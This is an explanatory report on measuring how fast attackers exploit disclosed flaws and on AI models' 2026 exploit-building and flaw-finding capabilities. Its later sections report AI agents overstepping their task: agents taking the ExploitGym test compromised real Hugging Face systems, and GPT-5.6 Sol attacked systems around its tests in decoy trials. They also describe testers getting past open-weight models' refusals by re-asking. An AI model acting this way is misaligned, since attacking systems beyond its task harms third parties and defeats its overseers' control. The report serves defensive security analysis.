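How soon attackers use a flaw seems to depend more on how hard the exploit is to write than on how much attention the flaw gets. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers quickly exploited a simple login flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once exploit code was public. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and public exploit code, because a reliable attack had to get past several built-in protections. Help Net Security reports that 72 percent of the 2023 flaws with public demonstration or exploit code were not known to have been exploited. AI should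 therefore affect the delay most for flaws that are hard to exploit, like Fortinet's, and an average over all flaws can hide that effect.

### A catalog that began in 2021

The main difficulty with the Zero Day Clock is its early years. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains how to recalculate the figures. Each interval runs from the date the CVE record was published in the US government's National Vulnerability Database to the earliest date in either CISA's or VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws. The calculation excludes flaws that seem to have been exploited more than 180 days before publication and groups the rest by the year in the CVE identifier.

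CISA published its catalog on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws, many of them years old. runZero's *KEVology* traces the catalog to a directive issued that month, which ordered federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a deadline. The catalog records when CISA added each flaw, not when attackers first used it. If attackers exploited a flaw within a day of its disclosure in July 2018, the delay calculated from the catalog alone would be more than three years.

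The last column of the table shows how large this effect could be. It counts the days from the middle of each year to the catalog's first day, which is the delay a typical flaw from that year would show even if attackers had used it immediately.

| Year of CVE | Flaws | Zero Day Clock's median | Exploited by the day of publication | From 1 July to CISA's first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% | 1,221 days |
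| 2019 | 295 | 485 days | 22% | 856 days |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 days | 23% | 490 days |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 31% | 125 days |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 days | 34% | – |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42% | – |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 48% | – |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54% | – |
| 2026 (to May) | 44 | 0 days | 68% | – |

The late start alone could produce a fall as steep as the one the Clock reports between 2018 and 2021. The Clock's medians are lower than those in the last column because some flaws have earlier dates from VulnCheck. For flaws published before 2022, the Clock also uses the date when exploit code appeared if no better date is available. This makes the old delays more realistic, but it means some end dates in the early years refer to published code, while those in later years refer to reports of attacks.

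Brian Martin, who blogs as Jericho and works on the competing commercial database VulnDB, criticised the project in March 2026 in *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*. He liked the idea but found that the site defined time to exploit both as the time from a CVE's disclosure to confirmed exploitation and as the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. The two end points can be months apart. An earlier description of the Clock's method ended the interval on the day demonstration code appeared on GitHub. The current guide excludes such code, except when it supplies stand-in dates for older flaws.

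Martin's second objection was that almost nobody kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018. The post says CISA's catalog started in October 2022, but it started in November 2021. The objection still holds, because both dates are years after the first flaws in the series.

The third concerned the start of the interval. A CVE record gives its own publication date, which may be long after the flaw became public. CVE-1999-0145, for instance, covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. A late record can make an n-day look like a zero-day. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on a blog on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March, and the CVE record appears on 10 March. The attack came four days after disclosure, but the Clock's method gives −5 days.

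This may explain why the Clock had about 320 zero-days for 2024 while VulnDB had 89. Martin has a commercial reason to prefer VulnDB, but Google, counting from the release of a patch, found only 78 that year. The Clock also counts a flaw as a zero-day if exploitation and publication happen on the same day. Martin concluded that the chart mostly reflects skewed data, but conceded that this was nearly impossible to prove without the raw records.

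Mayoral-Vilches (2026) defends the overall trend. *Certifying Ghosts* repeats the analysis with the EU's vulnerability database and finds median delays of 202 days for flaws published in 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that this isn't independent confirmation, because 1,628 of the 1,632 flaws are also in CISA's catalog, and draws no conclusions from flaws published before that catalog existed. Mayoral-Vilches also cautions that a median of exactly zero is partly due to records that give only the day.

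Between 2022 and 2023, the time fell from 68 days to 5 in the Clock's data and from 24 to 5 in the EU's. The catalog's late start cannot explain this drop. All the flaws had been public for more than two years when the researchers examined them. Either attackers or the people who compile catalogs may have become faster.

### Slow attacks that have not happened yet

An invented example shows another way the measured delay can fall while attackers' behavior stays the same. Suppose that each year's disclosures include 100 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, all made public on the same day to keep the arithmetic simple. Attackers exploit 40 within a month, after 10 days on average. They exploit 20 later in the first year, after 180 days on average, and the other 40 in years two to four, after 900 days on average.

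Somebody now compares a group disclosed four years ago, another disclosed one year ago and a third disclosed last month.

| Time since disclosure | Flaws exploited so far | Share of those exploited within a month | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 100 | 40% | 400 days |
| One year | 60 | 67% | 67 days |
| One month | 40 | 100% | 10 days |

The 60 slower cases in the newest group are missing only because they haven't happened yet. Their absence makes the average delay appear to fall by more than 97 percent, and makes attackers appear to exploit the newest flaws almost at once. Statisticians call this right truncation. It affects any series that includes only flaws known to have been exploited and groups them by when they became public.

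The Zero Day Clock's guide includes an audit dated 11 May 2026. By then, a flaw published on 1 January 2025 had been public for 495 days, so no flaw from 2025 could have a delay as long as the 2018 median of 771 days. For the 44 flaws from 2026, the delay could be at most 130 days. Their mean delay of 2.4 days will almost certainly rise as attackers start using flaws from 2026 that have been public for longer.

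Counts are more reliable than averages here, because missing slow cases lower the average time to exploitation but cannot inflate the number of fast cases. Based on the Clock's percentages, attackers had exploited about 150 of the flaws published in 2022 by the day of publication, about 300 of those from 2024 and about 260 of those from 2025. Truncation did not create this increase, but VulnCheck and CISA may have widened their coverage in those years, and a flaw whose CVE record is published late can be wrongly counted as a zero-day. Google's own count of zero-days was lower in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023.

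The usual remedy is to track every year's flaws for the same length of time. In the example, counting only attacks within a month of disclosure gives 40 for each group, which shows no change. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applied this remedy to CISA's catalog by keeping only flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median delay from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days, and CISA had listed 24 to 30 percent of the flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend in either figure.

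Two other analyses of the same catalog reached opposite results. Rapid7 found that the median delay fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 between 2024 and 2025, while the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The company appears to have grouped flaws by the year they were disclosed. Long delays had a year less to show up for the 2025 flaws, so one would expect the mean to fall by about half.

*The KEV gap* (Kjoelen, 2026) grouped flaws by the year CISA listed them and found that the delay was growing. Among flaws published since 2022, the median rose from 6 days in 2023 to 9 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 in the first part of 2026. This grouping has the opposite bias, because it allows longer delays in later years. A flaw published since 2022 could be at most two years old when CISA listed it in 2023, but more than four years old in 2026.

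The fixed window is the fairest of the three comparisons. It also helps explain the fall from 24 days to 5 in the EU data, which come almost entirely from CISA. If flaws that CISA listed within 90 days had similar times in 2022 and 2023, the difference must come mainly from flaws it listed after 90 days. CISA's catalog was only a few months old in early 2022, so its staff may still have been adding a backlog of older flaws.

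The window excludes every flaw that attackers start exploiting after three months. Lbath and colleagues' median would therefore not change if attackers began to exploit many old flaws that they had previously left alone, or stopped doing so.

### Listing dates are not attack dates

In May 2026, CISA added to its catalog the 2008 Windows flaw that the Conficker worm had used. Going by the listing date, attackers took more than 17 years to use the flaw, but Conficker was already spreading in late 2008. Kjoelen treats such entries as old flaws that attackers have returned to. That may be right, but then the listing date doesn't show how soon attackers first used the flaw. About one in six of the 740 flaws that CISA added between January 2023 and July 2026 was published before 2022.

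CISA can also be late to list new flaws. Netzer (2026), in *Exploited Before CISA KEV*, describes a flaw in Gogs, a program for hosting source code, that attackers used for 31 days before CISA listed it. No patch existed at the time. A 31-day error in dating the first attack is small for some purposes, but it's several times the median delay reported by Rapid7 and by Lbath et al.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, wanted to find out how long attackers exploit flaws before a fix exists, so they examined what recorded exploitation dates refer to. They combined CVE records, vendors' security notices, several catalogs and reports of sightings, and took the earliest evidence of each event for each flaw. All but two of the 3,758 exploited flaws in their data had a usable exploitation date.

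Most of those dates do not record an observed attack. For 2,401 flaws, the earliest evidence was the date a catalog listed them. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, nearly all by Shadowserver's honeypots, which detect only attacks on themselves. Another 343 came from Telegram messages sorted by an AI model, and nobody had measured how accurately it sorted them.

In 1,041 cases, the date was a day when a catalog listed many flaws at once or somebody imported a backlog into the database. The first day of CISA's catalog was one such day. The largest was 19 June 2026, when the database added 2,523 entries from one catalog. Attacks on these flaws had begun earlier, often years earlier.

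Only 590 of the flaws had a dated fix. Records for the others often listed a fix without its release date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 135 of the 590 because their exploitation date was only a batch date. For another 89, they could not tell whether the fix or the exploitation came first, because both had the same date and at least one had no time of day. Excluding these as well left 366 flaws.

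For 307 of these, the fix came before the recorded exploitation, by a median of 188 days. In most of these cases, a vendor fixed the flaw long before a catalog listed it, so the gap is a poor measure of when attacks began. For the other 59, evidence of a fix came after evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. The fix followed within a week for 27 and within 30 days for 49, and the longest gap was 489 days.

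The evidence is too indirect to treat 59 as the number of flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed, or 7.6 days as the time defenders went without one. In 50 cases the exploitation date was a catalog listing, so attacks may have started earlier and the true gap may be longer. In 42 cases the fix date came from Red Hat, which distributes other people's open-source software. The original developers may have published a fix sooner, so the true gap may be shorter. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the 7.6-day figure mostly measures the time from a catalog listing to a distributor's fix. Google has counted more than 59 zero-days in every year since 2021, so a total of 59 across all years is far too low.

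They also measured the more familiar interval from disclosure to exploitation. Excluding batch dates, recorded exploitation followed disclosure for 2,389 flaws, by a median of 298 days, and preceded it for only 69. Taken alone, this result suggests that defenders usually have most of a year to patch, while the Zero Day Clock suggests that they have no time. The two projects draw on some of the same catalogs, and their results differ mainly because they include different flaws and dates.

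These results are sensitive to errors in the recorded dates, even when the formula stays the same. In their first attempt, in October 2026, they counted 5,620 exploited flaws, 458 of which attackers seemed to have used before disclosure. They then found that one program had been recording the publication of exploit code as an attack, which accounted for 40 percent of the exploitation dates. Correcting this left 3,574 exploited flaws, only 86 of which had evidence of exploitation before disclosure. They later noticed that another catalog had given 375 entries the exact publication time of the CVE record as their listing date. Keeping those dates would have raised the final count of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157.

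They found these mistakes only because they could trace each date to its source. Mandiant and Rapid7 publish mostly totals and averages, so outsiders cannot check their figures in the same way.

### How much of the acceleration is real

Attackers probably use more zero-days than they did in the 2010s. Mandiant identified more than 200 zero-days that attackers used between 2012 and 2021, with the highest yearly total in 2021, and Google's later counts have stayed high. Better detection may explain part of the increase in these counts, but the late start of CISA's catalog does not, because Mandiant's count doesn't depend on it.

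Some evidence also suggests that attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws faster between 2020 and 2022. TechTarget reports that, among the prominent flaws Rapid7 selected for 2022, attackers exploited 56 percent within seven days of disclosure. That percentage was 12 percent higher than in 2021 and 87 percent higher than in 2020, which implies about 50 percent and 30 percent in those years. The median delay in 2022 was one day. Zero-days fell from 52 percent of the most widespread threats in 2021 to 43 percent in 2022, according to Rapid7's *2022 vulnerability intelligence report*, so they were not driving the increase between those two years. But Rapid7 chose the flaws for their importance, and flaws often become important because attackers use them quickly.

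Some attackers were already moving quickly in 2018 and 2019. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from those years that attackers apparently began to exploit within two days of the release of demonstration or exploit code. Attackers exploited two others within hours of the fix's release. A North Korean group had been using a flaw in Adobe Flash since September 2017. Within eight days of the flaw's disclosure in 2018, a Russian group was using it too, and criminals followed within about a month.

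The fall in the typical delay from years to days, by contrast, comes largely from how the data were collected. The late start of CISA's catalog could produce most of the drop before 2022, and too little time has passed for slow exploitation of the newest flaws to appear in the data. The fixed window shows no acceleration since 2022. Lbath and colleagues cite a similar finding from VulnCheck, that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure did not rise. Public exploit code did not appear sooner either. The median delay between the CVE record and public exploit code was one to two days from 2020 to 2025 and five days in 2026.

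Most of the reported fall in the time attackers take to use a disclosed flaw came before AI could have caused it. Google announced in 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, and Lbath and colleagues date to 2025 the ability to find, confirm and repair real flaws without human help. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days by 2025, with 58 days of that drop coming by 2023. In the Zero Day Clock's data, more than 99 percent of the fall in the median had happened by 2023. Mayoral-Vilches, who argues that AI agents have made existing security rules obsolete, also accepts that most of the decline came before such agents were in use.

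Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 5 days in 2023 to an estimated −7 in 2025. AI improved over the same period, but a higher share of zero-days or the discovery of earlier attacks could also explain the fall, and a few unusual flaws can shift a mean by much more than 12 days. Kutscher, who presented Mandiant's findings, did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Investigators can see which flaw an intruder used, but they usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

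CISA's catalog could also fail to show a real change in how quickly attackers act. It records only the day CISA lists a flaw, and CISA needs time to confirm an attack. If AI cut the delay between a fix and the first attack from three days to three hours, defenders would lose most of their time to respond, but the median delay in the catalog might hardly change.

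## What AI systems can do in finding flaws and building exploits

Controlled tests and the results of software makers who have used AI to search their own code are better evidence of what AI models can do than records of attacks. During 2026 the best models became able to turn a known flaw in a major web browser into a working exploit, often for a few hundred dollars. They also found thousands of serious flaws, though it is less clear that they are much better at finding them than earlier models were.

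### How an agent searches code

Long before language models, programmers searched for flaws automatically by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Better fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter those further. Fuzzing doesn't require an understanding of the program, but it mostly finds mistakes that cause a crash or some other visible error. It can miss a flaw that lets one customer of an online shop open another's invoices, because the program keeps running normally.

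An AI agent works more like a human reviewer. It is a language model that can run other programs and act on the results. It reads the code, guesses where the programmer made a mistake, then writes and runs a test. If the test fails, the agent revises its guess or moves on. If it succeeds, the agent writes a report, ideally with a demonstration that the flaw is real. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and the ability came with better general reasoning about code.

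The two methods can work together. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, built its AI search on top of its existing fuzzing system. They also warn against treating everything a model reports as a usable flaw. Only some reports turn out to be real vulnerabilities, attackers could realistically exploit only some of those, and fewer still lead to an attack that works against a well-protected system. News stories often call everything from an unconfirmed report to a working attack a "bug".

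### Simulated attacks on a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its shorter exercises, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

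OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in a later AISI comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for the older GPT-5.4. If AISI ran 21 exercises five times each, which would fit these percentages, GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts.

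AISI's longer test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 a month later, Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed a second network simulation that the first version had failed to complete. The newer version appears to be the one Anthropic had given its partners in April, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used a weaker, unfinished model.

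The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI later ran the same test on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) compared the result with other models' results.

| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, of 32 | Attempts that finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
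| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers made sure the attack could be completed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

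The absence of defenders matters most for the less reliable models. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who can keep trying has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. On a real network, any failed attempt could alert a defender.

### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI models only on building exploits. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build an exploit. An automatic scorer checks which of 16 abilities the exploit gives an attacker. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses.

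*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on two, and the other models compared reached it on none. The researchers work for Anthropic, but the benchmark's developers checked the results.

Average scores understate the gap between the models because they include partial exploits, which are of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview achieved 57 percent of the possible abilities and Kimi K3 achieved 32 percent, but Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution.

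Even the highest level gives an attacker control of only one browser tab. Chrome isolates its tabs from the rest of the computer, so the attacker would need at least one more flaw to take over the machine.

ExploitGym, another academic test, covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system, with several standard protections switched off. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the test's developers that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow a working exploit. By that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about a quarter of the possible cases. In 69 further attempts, it broke in through a flaw other than the one it was told to use.

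In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well models can work backwards from a security patch to an exploit. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. Each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. All the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The first demonstration against Windows took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight full Windows exploits took 5.7 hours.

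Attackers took more than a week to exploit most of the n-days in Mandiant's data for 2023. If a shortage of skilled labour caused the delay, models like this could remove most of it. They would make less difference to flaws that attackers ignored because too few machines had them.

### Models released since September 2026

Such tests go out of date quickly. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* reports that the best score on CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications, rose from 13 percent to 90 percent in less than a year. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench in September 2026.

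OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra built exploits for these far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. In the process, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra got out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer itself, the step that ExploitBench does not test.

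The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current products without planting flaws in them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that it could not yet break into fully hardened targets. OpenAI drew the stronger conclusion that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two firms tested different targets and may define "hardened" differently.

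Irregular also runs ten long attack scenarios, and several developers have published results for them. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores are comparable between developers.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Astra did not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. In Irregular's tests of this skill, Astra succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 percent. Defenses based on close network monitoring may therefore have weakened less than those that rely on attackers being unable to build exploits.

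Models have also broken into real systems. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking the ExploitGym test compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built decoys to see which models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra tried it in none.

### What an exploit costs

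Published costs come from different tasks and count different things, but they are all low compared with a specialist's wages.

| Task | System | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average task in a 2025 contest to find and fix flaws | Seven teams' AI systems | $152 |
| Full V8 exploit on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | About $220, ranging from $72 to $360 |
| Cheapest full V8 exploit on ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | $14 |
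| Exploits from one month's patches | Mythos Preview | A few thousand dollars in total |
| Exploit for one Firefox release | GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | About $1,000 |

The 2025 figure comes from a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. CERT-EU reports that the finalists found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code within four hours. The ExploitBench costs come from *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog post summarising the test's results. The Decoder reports Anthropic's estimate for a month's patches.

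Failed attempts can raise the real cost of an exploit. Mythos Preview fully exploited about half of the ExploitBench flaws. If the $220 figure covers only successful attempts, and failed ones cost about as much, an attacker who can't tell in advance which flaws the model can exploit would pay about $430 per exploit.

These sums are far smaller than the prices that brokers pay. In 2024 one broker offered up to $3 million for a way into Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone. The broker is buying a complete and reliable attack that nobody else knows about and that works on a product with the latest updates. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the price of such an attack will not fall to the cost of running a model. But a criminal who attacks people who patch late needs only an exploit for a flaw that the vendor has already fixed, which was enough for most exploit kits.

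The low costs therefore apply mainly to n-days, where the attacker already knows about the flaw. In the earlier accounting software example, a $200 exploit made it worthwhile to attack programs with only a few hundred users. Several of the costs in the table are close to $200, although V8 and Firefox are unusually well studied, and obscure business software might be easier or harder for a model to exploit.

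### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for defence, on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Independent researchers who sell their findings to software makers got no access, nor did companies in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

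Anthropic's Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders fix widely used software before attackers had an equally good model. By 22 May, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

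The figure of 10,000 combines the partners' own counts, most of which they have not published in detail. Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of the 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
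| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to developers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Announced in a public security notice | 65 |

Of the flaws that people checked, about 9 percent were not real, and another 28 percent were real but less serious than the model had estimated. If the unchecked ones are similar, the 6,202 flaws include nearly 3,900 serious ones.

By late May, developers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, partly because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic puts the average time to a patch at two weeks. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it will probably rise as developers finish the slower patches. Some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

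### Why published counts lag behind

The number of publicly recorded flaws has also surged. Epoch AI found that serious CVEs from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. Mythos Preview and Microsoft's own AI system for finding flaws, announced in May, are both likely causes.

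VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI, although Glasswing's partners had found about ten times that many serious flaws by May.

The gap exists partly because many of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day wait for a fix. A company that repairs its own internal systems may also publish nothing, and a CVE record doesn't have to mention that AI found the flaw. The people who handle reports are overloaded too. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) quotes Craig-Wood as saying that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE identifier, up from two or three days.

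In April 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, stopped accepting reports for its main open-source programme. CERT-EU says that a mix of real and worthless AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who checked them and the developers who fixed the flaws.

### Whether Mythos is better at finding flaws

The partners searched far more than before, so the surge in discoveries doesn't prove that the model is better at searching. Epoch AI examined the public evidence on finding flaws and building exploits, and reached a different conclusion about each.

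To measure exploit-building, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. For finding flaws, Epoch AI knew of no comparable public test that was still hard enough, and it considered Mythos Preview's practical advantage unclear. The surge in disclosures coincided with the usage credits, so the partners might have found many of the same flaws with an older model and the same budget.

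AI systems were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. AISLE, a security start-up, used its AI system to find all 12 flaws fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed. The company also says that small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

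The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But those tools may have left little to find. If so, curl is an early sign that searchers can find nearly all the flaws in a carefully maintained program. Defenders have the advantage in that situation, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

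Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. It can often build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so its skill at exploitation makes the search more useful as well. A formula from Pesoli and colleagues shows how much this can save. If a search produces N reports, of which a share s are real, each confirmed flaw costs

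(G + V) / (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating the reports and V the cost of checking them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, and an expert needs an hour to check each one, at $100 an hour. If 30 percent are real, a confirmed flaw costs $367. If 90 percent are real, it costs $122. If every report also comes with a working demonstration that cuts the check to six minutes, it costs $22.

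This saves attackers less work than it saves defenders, because attackers need only one working exploit and never had to check every report. Defenders have to examine each report, then write and test a fix that doesn't break anything else.

### Who can use these abilities

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted, but in June 2026 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with similar precautions on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful requests and added separate software to monitor users' requests.

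In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who is refused can reword the request and try again, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

A developer cannot apply such controls to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove its refusal training, nobody monitors what they do with it, and the developer can't take it back. Users may not even need to remove the refusal training. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's exercises, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

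For now, open-weight models are limited mainly by being less capable than closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this comparison does not show how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months.

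If that gap holds, open-weight models should reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026. In July, one such model, Kimi K3, failed to build any full exploits on ExploitBench. By late October, though, Epoch AI had used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to build working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Mozilla had already published fixes for the underlying flaws in the browser's source code, where anyone could read them, but had not yet sent them to users.

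Open-weight models are also cheap to run, so attackers can afford many failures. AISI compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on exercises that both always solved. It calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, each exercise cost an average of $12.50 with Claude and 28 cents with DeepSeek. AISI ran DeepSeek through another provider, so the actual cost may have been different.

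A gap of about half a year gives defenders with the best models a head start. That is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but many servers, routers and cameras will still be vulnerable because their owners take longer than that to install a fix, or never do.

### When a rumour is enough

Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready is hard for open-source projects, where volunteers often discuss changes in public. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, gave an example in August 2026. Developers had shared a security fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website began to receive probes for the same kind of flaw, as Willison reports.

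Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself. AI agents could find the flaw when given only a rough idea of what it was about, so an attacker who had heard a rumour could have exploited it well before the public fix. Claude Fable refused the task, and he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A vague hint helps because it shrinks the search. If a program has 1,000 files and the rumour points to ten of them, an agent can spend a hundred times as much effort on each one for the same total effort. The agent also knows that there is a flaw to find.

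The probes are weaker evidence than the experiment. Scanners test websites for common flaws all the time, and Madhavapeddy's account doesn't give the number of similar probes on an ordinary day. A probe also doesn't show that anyone broke in. In the experiment, one person with a model that anybody can download found a secret flaw from a rough description, and that result doesn't depend on what attackers did.

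If this works for other programs, a 90-day wait protects users only while nobody outside the project hears about the flaw. The risk grows with each person who learns of it and with any public code change that hints at it. Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects will have to handle security fixes differently. A reader's comment below Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, lists some proposals, including preparing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having the networks that deliver web pages block attacks until users have updated. Preparing fixes in private would give up some of the openness that lets volunteers check one another's work.

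## Whether attacks have risen since AI began finding flaws in bulk

Software makers used AI to find thousands of serious flaws in 2026. If attackers had gained as much, more flaws should have turned up in real attacks. A few documented cases show attackers using AI to build exploits, but the overall effect is unclear because the statistics differ. VulnCheck counted 10 percent more newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year than in the previous six months. Google, which counts differently, found a two-thirds rise in the monthly number.

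### Attacks that used AI

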